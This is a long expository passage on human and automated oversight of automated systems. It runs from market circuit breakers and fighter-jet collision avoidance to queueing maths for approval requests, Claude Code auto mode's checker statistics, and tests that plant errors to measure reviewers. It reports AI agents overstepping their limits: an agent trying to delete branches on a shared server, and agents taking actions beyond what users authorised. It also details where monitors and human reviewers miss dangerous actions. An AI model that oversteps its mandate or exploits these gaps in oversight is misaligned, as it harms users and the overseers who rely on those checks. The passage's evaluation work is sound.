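A designer can also make the machine wait. Stock markets do this with circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far or too fast. Regulators and exchanges set the thresholds in advance, so nobody has to approve a halt during a crash.

Much of the current American system dates from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, lost nearly 10% within minutes. According to Scharre, an automated program completed in 20 minutes a sale that would normally have taken several hours, and high-speed trading programs reacted to it and to one another. Investigators have since disputed how much each contributed to the crash, and prosecutors charged a trader in London with manipulating the market.

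Just before the recovery, an automatic safeguard at the main exchange for stock-index futures stopped trading in the most important contract for five seconds. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by American market regulators, found that selling pressure eased during the pause and that prices steadied once trading resumed. Five seconds is too short for a person to work out what is happening, so the pause probably helped by interrupting the programs' reactions to one another.

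Longer halts give people time to think. Under current American rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500, a broad share index, stops trading in all shares for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The 7% threshold stopped trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. Trading in individual shares can also be halted. Scharre notes that this normally happened a handful of times a day, but happened more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015.

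Badly chosen thresholds can make a panic worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Because the thresholds were so close, traders had a reason to sell quickly after the first halt, before the market closed. The market closed early on two days in the first week, and regulators then suspended the rule.

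Markets can stop because an outside authority controls them all, but Scharre points out that nobody can call a "time out" in war. A grid operator can't stop the current either, but the control room can slow its own program, for example by allowing only one switching step every 30 seconds, so that the operator can see each step's effect before the next. The pauses would use up part of the ten minutes, so the program should skip them when the line is about to trip.

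### Acting when no person could

Some decisions can't be delayed long enough for a person to answer. A fighter pilot in a tight turn can lose consciousness because the force drains blood from the brain, and the aircraft may then hit the ground within seconds. An unconscious pilot can't consent, so a rule that requires consent before the machine acts would not prevent the crash.

In 2014 the United States Air Force began equipping F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. A computer repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it pulled up at once, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When the aircraft has almost no room left to recover, the system rolls it level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, though a conscious pilot can override it.

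The designers had three requirements, in order of importance: do no harm, stay out of the pilot's way, and prevent collisions. They put preventing collisions last because pilots would switch off a system that interrupted deliberate low flying. The system therefore waits longer to act than an alert pilot normally would, and pilots rarely notice it in ordinary flight.

In May 2016, a student pilot in Arizona passed out during a training flight, and his F-16 dived towards the ground while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The aircraft's automatic ground-collision avoidance system pulled it out of the dive. By the early 2020s, the Air Force and Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop the system, credited it with saving at least ten pilots. Both organisations have an interest in its success, and a conscious pilot might sometimes have pulled up in time anyway. The Arizona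 case is much stronger evidence than the total because the pilot was unconscious and couldn't have pulled up himself. The system's terrain map can't help it to avoid other aircraft.

The arrangement works partly because an unnecessary pull-up usually causes only a few seconds' delay and some annoyance, while failing to act can be fatal. The system also has one narrow task, avoiding the ground, which does not move. Patriot's automatic mode acted with similar speed, but it had to tell friends from enemies, and a mistaken shot could kill someone.

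The relay that trips the overloaded line lies between these two cases. It acts when the operator has run out of time, and its task is as narrow as avoiding the ground. But disconnecting the line can overload its neighbours, so a mistaken trip may do much more harm than an unnecessary pull-up. Engineers therefore have to test the relay's setting against the rest of the network beforehand, while there is still time to reconsider it.

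## Handling a stream of approval requests

So far the grid operator has dealt with one alarm at a time, but many reviewers answer small requests all day. Suppose the planning program also sends the operator 100 requests an hour to approve routine adjustments, such as raising a transformer's voltage by one step. At 45 seconds each, an hour's requests take 75 minutes to answer.

The workload is the arrival rate times the time per request. If 100 requests arrive each hour and each takes 45 seconds, the workload is 125% of the operator's time. The operator answers 80 requests an hour, so the backlog grows by 20 an hour. After an eight-hour shift, 160 requests are waiting, which is two hours of work for the next person. To avoid a backlog, the operator has to spend 36 seconds or less on each request, without taking a break or doing anything else.

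### Why waits grow before the reviewer is fully busy

Even a workload below 100% can cause long waits, because requests come in bunches. The standard formula for a single queue gives the average time a request waits before the reviewer turns to it:

average wait = time per request × workload ÷ (1 − workload)

The formula assumes that requests arrive at random, that one reviewer answers them in order, and that most take a short time while a few take much longer. If the reviewer spends an average of 45 seconds on each request, the waits are as follows.

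| Requests per hour | Workload | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 50% | 45 seconds |
| 60 | 75% | 2 minutes 15 seconds |
| 72 | 90% | 6 minutes 45 seconds |
| 76 | 95% | 14 minutes 15 seconds |
| 79 | 99% | 59 minutes 15 seconds |

If a reviewer can answer 80 requests an hour, going from 40 to 60 arrivals an hour adds a minute and a half to the average wait, while going from 76 to 79 adds 45 minutes. The wait grows faster near capacity because the reviewer has less spare time to clear a backlog. Suppose ten requests have piled up. With 40 arriving an hour, the backlog shrinks by 40 an hour and is gone in 15 minutes. With 76 arriving, it shrinks by only four an hour and takes two and a half hours to clear, and by then another burst of requests has probably arrived.

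At a workload of 90%, a request with a ten-minute decision window would spend more than six minutes in the queue on average. If every review took exactly 45 seconds, the waits would be half as long but would rise with workload in the same proportion. A designer who wants quick answers therefore has to leave reviewers idle for part of the day.

Coding agents usually stop until their user answers, so the backlog of requests can't grow without limit, but the agents sit idle. Suppose a user takes 45 seconds to answer each request and runs four agents, each of which works for one minute between requests. Answering all four takes three minutes, so each agent works for only one minute in every three. The user can see them waiting and has a strong reason to click faster. Running several agents at once is common enough that Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article for the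 AI company Anthropic, quotes an engineer who usually has three or four sessions open.

### What users of a coding agent approve

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask its users for permission before most commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the agent's plans for whole pieces of work.

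Most of the single requests were for safe, routine commands, so a careful user would also have approved nearly all of them. Users' settings are better evidence that they had grown tired of answering. By June 2026, 62% of users had used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

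*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that inadequate review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without approval, as the *Don't ask again* option does. In 31, the request gave too little information to judge. Some reports fell into both groups. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. A user who sees only the script's name can't judge that code, however carefully they read the request.

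### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic also tested how often people stop a dangerous command. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

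The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated checker, a language model that reviews the agent's actions in a setting called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed six that they stopped.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
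| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the checker could stop a command, the two together would have caught 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the checker alone.

People also did worse on the dangerous commands that the checker allowed, where human review was most needed. They stopped 5% of these, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Some commands may have been harder for both people and software to recognise as dangerous.

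The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the checker's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but part of it may arise because people who approve quickly get through more requests and so are overrepresented in the later results. Anthropic does not say how it chose when the dangerous request would appear.

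The study has other limits. The testers worked in a test environment with no project of their own to lose, so they had less reason to read carefully. Each saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether people become more careful after a mistake, as they did in the life-support experiments. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the checker stopped. Anthropic was reporting on its own product, in a post explaining why it was making that product the default.

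Anthropic reports that, among real-use sessions its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, perhaps according to the task, and a language model graded the harm. The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it does not show how common harm is in ordinary ones.

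The software developer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that an automated checker is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. In an independent stress test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave auto mode deliberately ambiguous tasks, and it missed some actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

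### Comparing the remedies

A designer can cut the number of requests in several ways. The table applies each one to 100 steps an hour. The figures are invented and leave the person at least two minutes for each item they still review.

| Remedy | What the person reviews each hour | Workload | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 steps, 45 seconds each | 125% | A backlog grows or the person stops reading |
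| Approving plans | 5 plans, 3 minutes each | 25% | A step goes beyond the plan |
| Grouping by risk | 10 irreversible steps, 2 minutes each | 33% | A dangerous step is in a harmless group |
| Limits set in advance | 20 steps outside the limits, 2 minutes each | 67% | The limits are too broad, or leave most decisions for later |
| Sampling | 10 random steps, 2 minutes each, after they have run | 33% | Most mistakes go through unseen |
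| Automated first check | 5 steps that the checker flags, 2 minutes each | 17% | The checker misses a dangerous step |

### Approving plans and grouping by risk

A plan gives the user more to judge than a single step does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and finds that most requests in everyday use show a raw command on one line, while plans and previews of changes are the most informative. This may help explain why users rejected plans much more often. But a user can reject a safe plan because they want something else, so the 39% does not measure how many dangerous plans users caught.

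A plan can also leave out details that matter. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old working copies of the code. The agent found matching branches on the shared server and tried to delete them, though the user may have meant only those on their own computer. A plan with the line "delete old branches" would have looked fine. Plan approval therefore needs a second mechanism that stops any step outside the plan. On the grid, the program could carry out an approved switching plan without further questions but halt if a breaker's state differed from the state assumed in the plan.

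Grouping by risk works best when the groups depend on what an action can do and whether anyone can undo it. In auto mode, Claude Code reads and searches files without a check. It also edits files inside the project without one, because developers can restore earlier versions from version control. Commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the checker.

Some designers would give an agent more freedom based on its record. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a practitioner's rule that a type of action can run without approval once people approve about 95% of such requests unchanged, while irreversible actions always need approval. The practitioner didn't measure how well this threshold works. Claude Code's users approved 97% of all requests, so the rule could let many types of action run without approval just because people had stopped reading the requests.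 *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than a wish to let the agent decide. A safer rule would count only approvals from a small sample that somebody had examined closely.

### Limits set in advance

Rules written beforehand should save the most attention, since a person decides once about a type of action and the software applies that decision every time. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

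One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a language model let eight actions run and passed ten to the person. People in the third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Every action | Automated first check | Rules set in advance |
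| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests the person answered | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Out-of-scope actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

People with their own rules blocked the fewest out-of-scope actions. The difference from the first group was statistically reliable, but the difference from the second was not after correction for multiple comparisons. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which left the decision to the person. Of the 148 out-of-scope actions that ran in this group, people had approved 133 when the agent asked, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

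Choosing "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" only postpones the decision to a moment when the person is busier, though it may seem cautious. Every private-data action in the simulated day was out of scope, so "never" would have blocked them all without hindering the tasks, but only ten of 35 people chose it. When they set the rule, people could not know that all of these actions would be out of scope, so it was reasonable to want to see each case.

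Yan's experiment compared three complete designs, so it does not explain why people with rules approved more when asked. It lasted about 11 minutes and put nobody's money at risk. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after the first random assignment, although the result was similar without them. Some approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which was outside the task but harmless.

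Rules can also be too broad. Anthropic reports that about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Many of these rules allowed any command beginning with the name of a programming language, such as Python, which is practically the same as allowing every command. Auto mode ignores such broad rules.

Software can't enforce some sensible rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security instructions that developers write for Claude Code with its built-in permission settings. An automatic classifier estimated that the settings could cover 16.6% of the instructions, and human checks suggested that the true figure was well below that. "Never commit secrets", for example, depends on what a file contains, which no permission setting inspects. The agent may follow the instruction, but the settings won't stop it if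 it doesn't.

For the grid, good limits would be narrow and numerical. The program might be allowed to change a transformer's voltage one step at a time, up to four times an hour, as long as every line stayed below 85% of its rating. Equipment can check each of these conditions without interpreting anyone's words.

### Sampling

When people can easily undo an action, they can review some actions after they have run. Suppose the program makes 1,000 small adjustments a day and an engineer examines 50 at random, spending two minutes on each, or an hour and 40 minutes in total. If 2% of the adjustments are wrong, the engineer has a 64% chance of finding at least one mistake on the first day and a 99% chance within five days.

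Sampling reveals when a program regularly makes mistakes, but each mistake still has a 95% chance of escaping notice, so sampling is a poor safeguard against a rare action that could black out a city. The sample has to be random, because an engineer who picks only requests that look suspicious will learn little about mistakes that look normal.

### An automated first check

A first check has to be quick, and it mustn't stop too many harmless actions. Auto mode checks actions in two stages. The first immediately allows or blocks each action, leaning towards blocking. The second reconsiders only the blocked actions, reasoning at more length. In tests described in Anthropic's earlier post, the first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones that Claude had really attempted. With both stages, the checker wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions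 but missed 17% of the dangerous ones.

The second stage makes the checker much less annoying but lets more dangerous actions through. Another design would send a person the actions that the first stage blocks. At 100 requests an hour, nearly all harmless, the person would have eight or nine to review, which would take less than 20 minutes at two minutes each. A careful reviewer might catch some of the dangerous actions that the second stage lets through. Anthropic has not published a test of this arrangement, but an engineer at the robotics company Nuro built something similar. According to Vorwerck, his prototype approved the routine 90% of actions automatically and sent sensitive ones to a person. He dropped it when auto mode became available.

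Yan's experiment suggests that the person may not catch much. The language model in the second group passed all seven out-of-scope actions to people, who still approved 46% of them. A flag helps only if the person understands why the action was flagged. The request could include the reason, for example, "You asked to cancel one job, and this command cancels twelve."

In auto mode, the checker blocks an action without asking the user, and the agent looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. That figure measures convenience, but having fewer interruptions also leaves the user more attention for each one.

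Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure and may be a step backwards for someone who actually checks every action. An engineer at the software company Gusto still verifies each step by hand when his session can change live systems. By November 2026, interactive sessions started in auto mode by default on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of proposed and commercial systems, criticizes the choice users often face between constant requests and an automated reviewer they have little or no control over.

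### Whether the checker shares the generator's blind spots

If similar models propose and check actions, the checker may miss the same mistakes the agent makes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) shows how to measure this. Suppose an agent proposes a dangerous action in 2% of cases, and its checker misses 10% of dangerous actions written by people. If the two fail independently, 2 dangerous actions get through in every 1,000 cases. If the checker instead misses half of the agent's dangerous actions, 10 get through.

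Ghanem's measure divides the checker's miss rate on the generator's mistakes by its miss rate on mistakes from an independent source. In the example, that is 50% divided by 10%, or 5. A result of 1 means the failures are independent.

Anthropic's figures aren't enough to calculate this ratio. The checker missed 11% of 1,053 commands that Anthropic had planted rather than taken from the agent's own attempts. In the earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted. Shared blind spots could explain the higher rate, but the tests also used different kinds of danger and probably different versions of the checker.

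The concern that models which build, defend and test software could all fail together is reasonable, though Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet measured whether they do. He cites research which found that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. People have common blind spots too. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programs that people had written independently from the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

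Using a model from another company removes only part of the overlap, because most models are trained on much of the same public text. A check that uses a different method helps more. Ghanem recommends fixed-rule analysis programs and mathematical proofs for the kinds of fault they cover. On the grid, a power-flow simulation can reject a plan that overloads a line even if a language model approved it, unless the simulation and the model rely on the same outdated map.

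Limiting the checker's input can also reduce the overlap. Claude Code's checker receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a plausible excuse from the agent can't affect its decision.

Having a person review what the checker allows does not automatically solve the problem, since the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that it missed. A person is more useful for clarifying what they have agreed to, which no machine can settle. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Only the user knows what they meant by "clean up old branches", and they can answer "Do you also want to delete the copies on the shared server?" in a few seconds.

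### When a company doubled its code output

Before a change goes into shared code, programmers normally submit it as a pull request, which colleagues can comment on, approve or reject. Merging adds the change to the shared code, and a revert removes it again. The records of these steps let a company see what happens to human review when machines speed up the work.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double their merged pull requests. By the end of the study, active developers were submitting an average of 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice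 as much to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for close review and to have met the extra demand with quick approvals. If the percentages apply to the whole volume, about nine times as many changes as before received no human review.

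Waits also grew as volume overtook review capacity. At the peak in 2025, one pull request in ten took 66 hours or more from first commit to merge. The delay later shrank, mainly because more changes were merged without close human review. Among changes that still received close review, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the rise.

The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, and after an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to submit a fix than a new feature. He et al. also describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. These results suggest that not every change needs a human reader to prevent immediate problems.

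The merge and revert rates do not establish that human review was useless. A merge rate is a poor measure of quality once the standard for merging has changed. A revert requires someone to notice a problem, which becomes less likely when fewer people have read the code. Reverts also miss security holes, slow damage to the code's structure and the loss of staff who understand the code. Automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or people may never have caught much. The study can't separate these explanations because the company did not randomly assign changes to human or automated review.

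Human review has also declined outside this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations working on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI. For contributors who ran fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes made by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) studied developers who nearly all had experience of AI review, and its results did not support the claim that AI review eliminates the difficulty of reviewing so much code.

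Each month, a company in this position could have experienced engineers pick 200 merged changes at random from those no person had read and examine them as closely as they would have in 2024. If the engineers found serious flaws in six, about 3% of the unread changes would probably need attention, and the company could see which kinds of change to send back to human reviewers first.

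## Testing whether the person's choice improves decisions

A company can sample unread changes to learn which problems get through without review. It also needs to know whether reviewers catch problems in the changes they do read. The share of proposals that reviewers approve is the easiest figure to obtain, but it doesn't show whether they catch any.

Suppose two reviewers each judge the same 1,000 proposals, 50 of which are wrong, and each rejects 30.

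| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Wrong proposals rejected, of 50 | 10 | 2 |
| Sound proposals rejected, of 950 | 20 | 28 |
| Share of wrong proposals caught | 20% | 4% |

A reviewer who rejected 30 proposals at random would catch one or two of the wrong ones, so the second reviewer may be doing no better than chance. The override rate, which is the share of proposals a reviewer rejects, doesn't distinguish the two reviewers either, since it is 3% for both. Approval and override rates also depend on how often the program is wrong. If it improved until only ten proposals in 1,000 were wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them and could be mistaken for a careless one.

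Even the first reviewer increases the number of mistakes, from 50 to 60. Without a reviewer, 50 wrong proposals go ahead. With the first reviewer, 40 wrong proposals go ahead and 20 sound ones don't. This review is worthwhile only if a wrong proposal that goes ahead does more than twice as much harm as a sound one that doesn't. For the second reviewer, the harm would have to be more than 14 times as great. Either review also takes 12.5 hours, at 45 seconds a proposal.

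### Sensitivity and readiness to reject

An approval rate reflects both how well a reviewer tells wrong proposals from sound ones and how suspicious the reviewer has to be before rejecting one. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing how people tell a signal from background noise, separates the two, calling the first sensitivity and the second the criterion. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied the theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

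The theory assumes that every proposal arouses some suspicion in the reviewer, who rejects it if the suspicion passes a cut-off. Suspicion follows a bell curve for sound proposals and a curve of the same width, shifted towards more suspicion, for wrong ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations.

The first reviewer rejects 20% of wrong proposals, so the cut-off is 0.84 standard deviations above the peak for wrong proposals. The same reviewer rejects 2.1% of sound proposals, so the cut-off is 2.03 standard deviations above the peak for sound ones. Sensitivity is the distance between the two peaks, which is 2.03 − 0.84 = 1.19, or about 1.2. For the second reviewer, the cut-off is 1.75 above the first peak and 1.89 above the second, so the sensitivity is only about 0.1. A reviewer who couldn't tell wrong proposals from sound ones would have a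 sensitivity of zero.

The criterion is the distance from the midpoint between the peaks to the cut-off, which is 1.44 for the first reviewer and 1.82 for the second. With a criterion of zero, a reviewer would wrongly reject sound proposals at the same rate as they wrongly approve bad ones. Both values are far above zero, so both reviewers are reluctant to reject.

If a manager tells both reviewers to be stricter until each catches half of the wrong proposals, and their sensitivity stays the same, the first will also reject about 111 of the 950 sound proposals and the second about 423. Stricter instructions can make good use of the first reviewer's judgement, but the second needs to learn to recognise errors or get better information about them.

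Warnings about automation bias can have the same effect as the manager's instruction. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) cautions that measures against the bias may lead people to discount correct output. An organisation that counted only the errors caught would mistake this discounting for better judgement. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that accuracy and agreement with the AI can also hide a change in the criterion.

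### Person, machine and both on the same cases

Joint performance is the quality of the decisions that a person and a machine make together, compared with each alone. To measure it on the grid, engineers could take 200 recorded alarms that weren't used to build the program and agree on the best plan for each. The program's first-ranked plans give the machine's score. Half the operators handle the first 100 alarms with the program and the other 100 without it, and the rest do the reverse, so nobody sees an alarm twice and neither condition gets the easier alarms. Within each half, some operators should start unaided so practice doesn't favour one condition. Everyone has the usual ten minutes, and a plan chosen after that counts as no plan.

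A test that replays only recorded alarms can underrate the operator, because it leaves out information the operator would have had from other sources. If the operator would have learned by telephone that a crew was working beside a line, the recording should include that call.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) shows how to calculate what a person and an automated checker should achieve together. If their evidence is independent and they use all of it, the square of their joint sensitivity is the sum of the squares of their individual sensitivities. Say the person has a sensitivity of 1.645, enough to catch 50% of errors while rejecting 5% of sound work, and the checker has 2.5. The squares, 2.71 and 6.25, add up to 8.96, so the joint sensitivity is the square root of that, 2.99. Together they should catch about 91% of errors while still rejecting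 5% of sound work.

Now suppose that the person and the checker together catch only 75% of errors, when the checker alone would have caught about 80%. Their joint sensitivity is then 2.32, lower than the checker's own. A shortfall from 91% could mean that both catch the same errors, or that the person defers to the checker. But a person who always deferred would match the checker's 80%, so this person must sometimes have overruled the checker when it was right. Gan and Gan add that a checker that reports only "pass" or "fail", without a score, will cause some shortfall by itself.

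### Planting errors without notice

Real errors in daily work may be too rare to give a useful count, and the ones that reviewers miss may never be discovered. An evaluator can therefore plant known errors among the ordinary proposals. Reviewers should know that this happens but not when, and the system must block a planted proposal even if someone approves it, as in the Claude Code tester study.

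Small tests give imprecise results. If a reviewer catches 10 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 20%, and the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.11

The true rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 31%. Narrowing this range by half would require 200 errors. At one planted request an hour, planting even 50 takes more than six eight-hour shifts, so an organisation will usually have to pool results from several reviewers.

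The test also needs sound proposals, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. For a reviewer who catches half of the wrong proposals and rejects 5% of the sound ones, Gan and Gan put the standard error of d′ (a measure of how well the reviewer tells the two apart) at about 0.25 with 100 proposals of each kind. Increasing the number of sound proposals to 400 reduces it to 0.16.

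The planted errors also can't be too easy to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of whether AI reviewers would find 100 errors planted in psychology papers, ten in each. The first versions were too basic, and the AI models found them too easily. The test's designer had to delete text as well as insert mistakes, so that a reviewer had to notice missing information. On the grid, a planted plan could lower one station's output but leave out which other station will make up the shortfall.

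An evaluator can plant an error before an automated first check, which tests the check and the person together, or after it, which tests only the person. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes the combined test for companies whose AI systems do much of their research, counting the flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the staff. According to the paper, nobody has yet run or published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

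### What airports have found

Airports have planted errors in ordinary work for years. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. If the screening officer reports it, the system immediately reveals that the threat was artificial. Many countries require the practice. In the United States, officers whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

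The practice may improve detection as well as measure it. Studies cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that detection rates rose in airports that adopted the system compared with those that didn't, and that officers found the work more engaging. But the airports that adopted it may have differed from the others in other ways. The system's performance data are classified, so outsiders can't check how well it works now.

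Becker and colleagues tested one possible reason for an improvement. People, including trained radiologists and airport officers, miss more targets when targets are rare. In one experiment, 81 people searched for a T or an O among similar letters. Adding displays that always contained a target raised the share of ordinary targets they found from 68.7% to 74.4%, and they hardly ever reported a target that wasn't there.

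Most of the gain was for the letter that appeared in 80% of the extra displays. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance. In a related experiment, Becker and colleagues tracked eye movements and found that people looked more often at shapes resembling the letter that had appeared most in the extra displays.

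The experiments used simple letters, and most real errors are more varied. Still, the results suggest that a control room that plants only outdated-map errors will overestimate how well its operators find other types. Planting one error in 20 requests when real errors occur once in 300 may also overstate the catch rate, because errors are more common in the test. The evaluator should rotate the types of error and reserve some types for occasional tests.

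Unrealistic images are another problem. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that some projected images contain visible artefacts or show implausible scenes. An officer who recognises an artefact gets credit for a detection without showing that they would notice a real weapon.

A monthly standard can also change how people work. If it counts only catches, an officer can raise their score by flagging more bags, which then need a second search. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers may use the data for other purposes, and that people adapt to whatever the organisation measures. They suggest responding to missed planted errors with a break, a change of task or retraining. Reviewers are more likely to cooperate if a miss leads to a break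 than if it reduces their pay.

### Recording how people review

To learn why people miss errors, the evaluator needs not just a catch rate but also a record of how long each option was open, which evidence the reviewer looked at, and whether they changed their mind. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while approvals stay constant, or that don't grow when the work becomes more complex. They also suggest checking whether people ask for more information when the stakes rise. None of these signs proves carelessness, since an experienced reviewer may have become faster. The evaluator can use the planted errors to tell carelessness from skill, because a reviewer who speeds up and still catches as many of them has improved.

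The evaluator should count changes of mind separately for correct and incorrect advice, as Berger did across ten datasets. People switched to the AI's answer in 34% of cases where the AI was right and they had disagreed, and in 20% of cases where the AI was wrong and they had been right. Counting a switch to correct advice as a hit and a switch to wrong advice as a false alarm gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.4, so on average people could tell good advice from bad only slightly better than chance.

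The evaluator can also track real defects. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording whether a person reviewed each AI-generated piece of work, how much AI helped with the review, and whether anyone found a defect during review, afterwards or only in use. These records cover kinds of error that nobody thought to plant, but they miss defects that nobody finds.

The evaluator should test the person when rested, again late in a shift, and again after months of use. Comparing these results requires larger samples than measuring a single catch rate. If the catch rate falls from 20% early in a shift to 10% late in it, a test with 50 planted errors at each time will often miss the difference. About 200 at each time would give an 80% chance of detecting it.

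The later tests should include some cases that people handle without the machine, because people who have lost the skill to work alone may still do well with help. The tests should also score the machine alone on new cases. If its sensitivity has fallen, the work may have changed in ways the machine no longer handles well, even though it appears to be running normally.

### The average result across experiments

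An organisation that hasn't tested its own staff can't assume that a person and a machine will do better together than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

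Combinations of a person and an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). For decisions among fixed options, the loss was 0.27. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as the grid operator does.

The average hides a large difference. When people were better than the AI, combining them produced a gain over both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, combining them produced a loss compared with the AI alone (g = −0.54). One of the pooled studies used the same screen and equally accurate AI for two of its tasks:

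| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The researchers hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. That would explain the bird result, where the person and the AI together did much better than either alone.

The comparison is strict because the analysis picks the better of person and AI after seeing their scores, which slightly overstates how good the better one is when the two are close. The pooled scores also don't show whether people prevented the most harmful mistakes. A person who lowers average accuracy by two points but stops the one plan that would black out a city may be well worth keeping in the decision.

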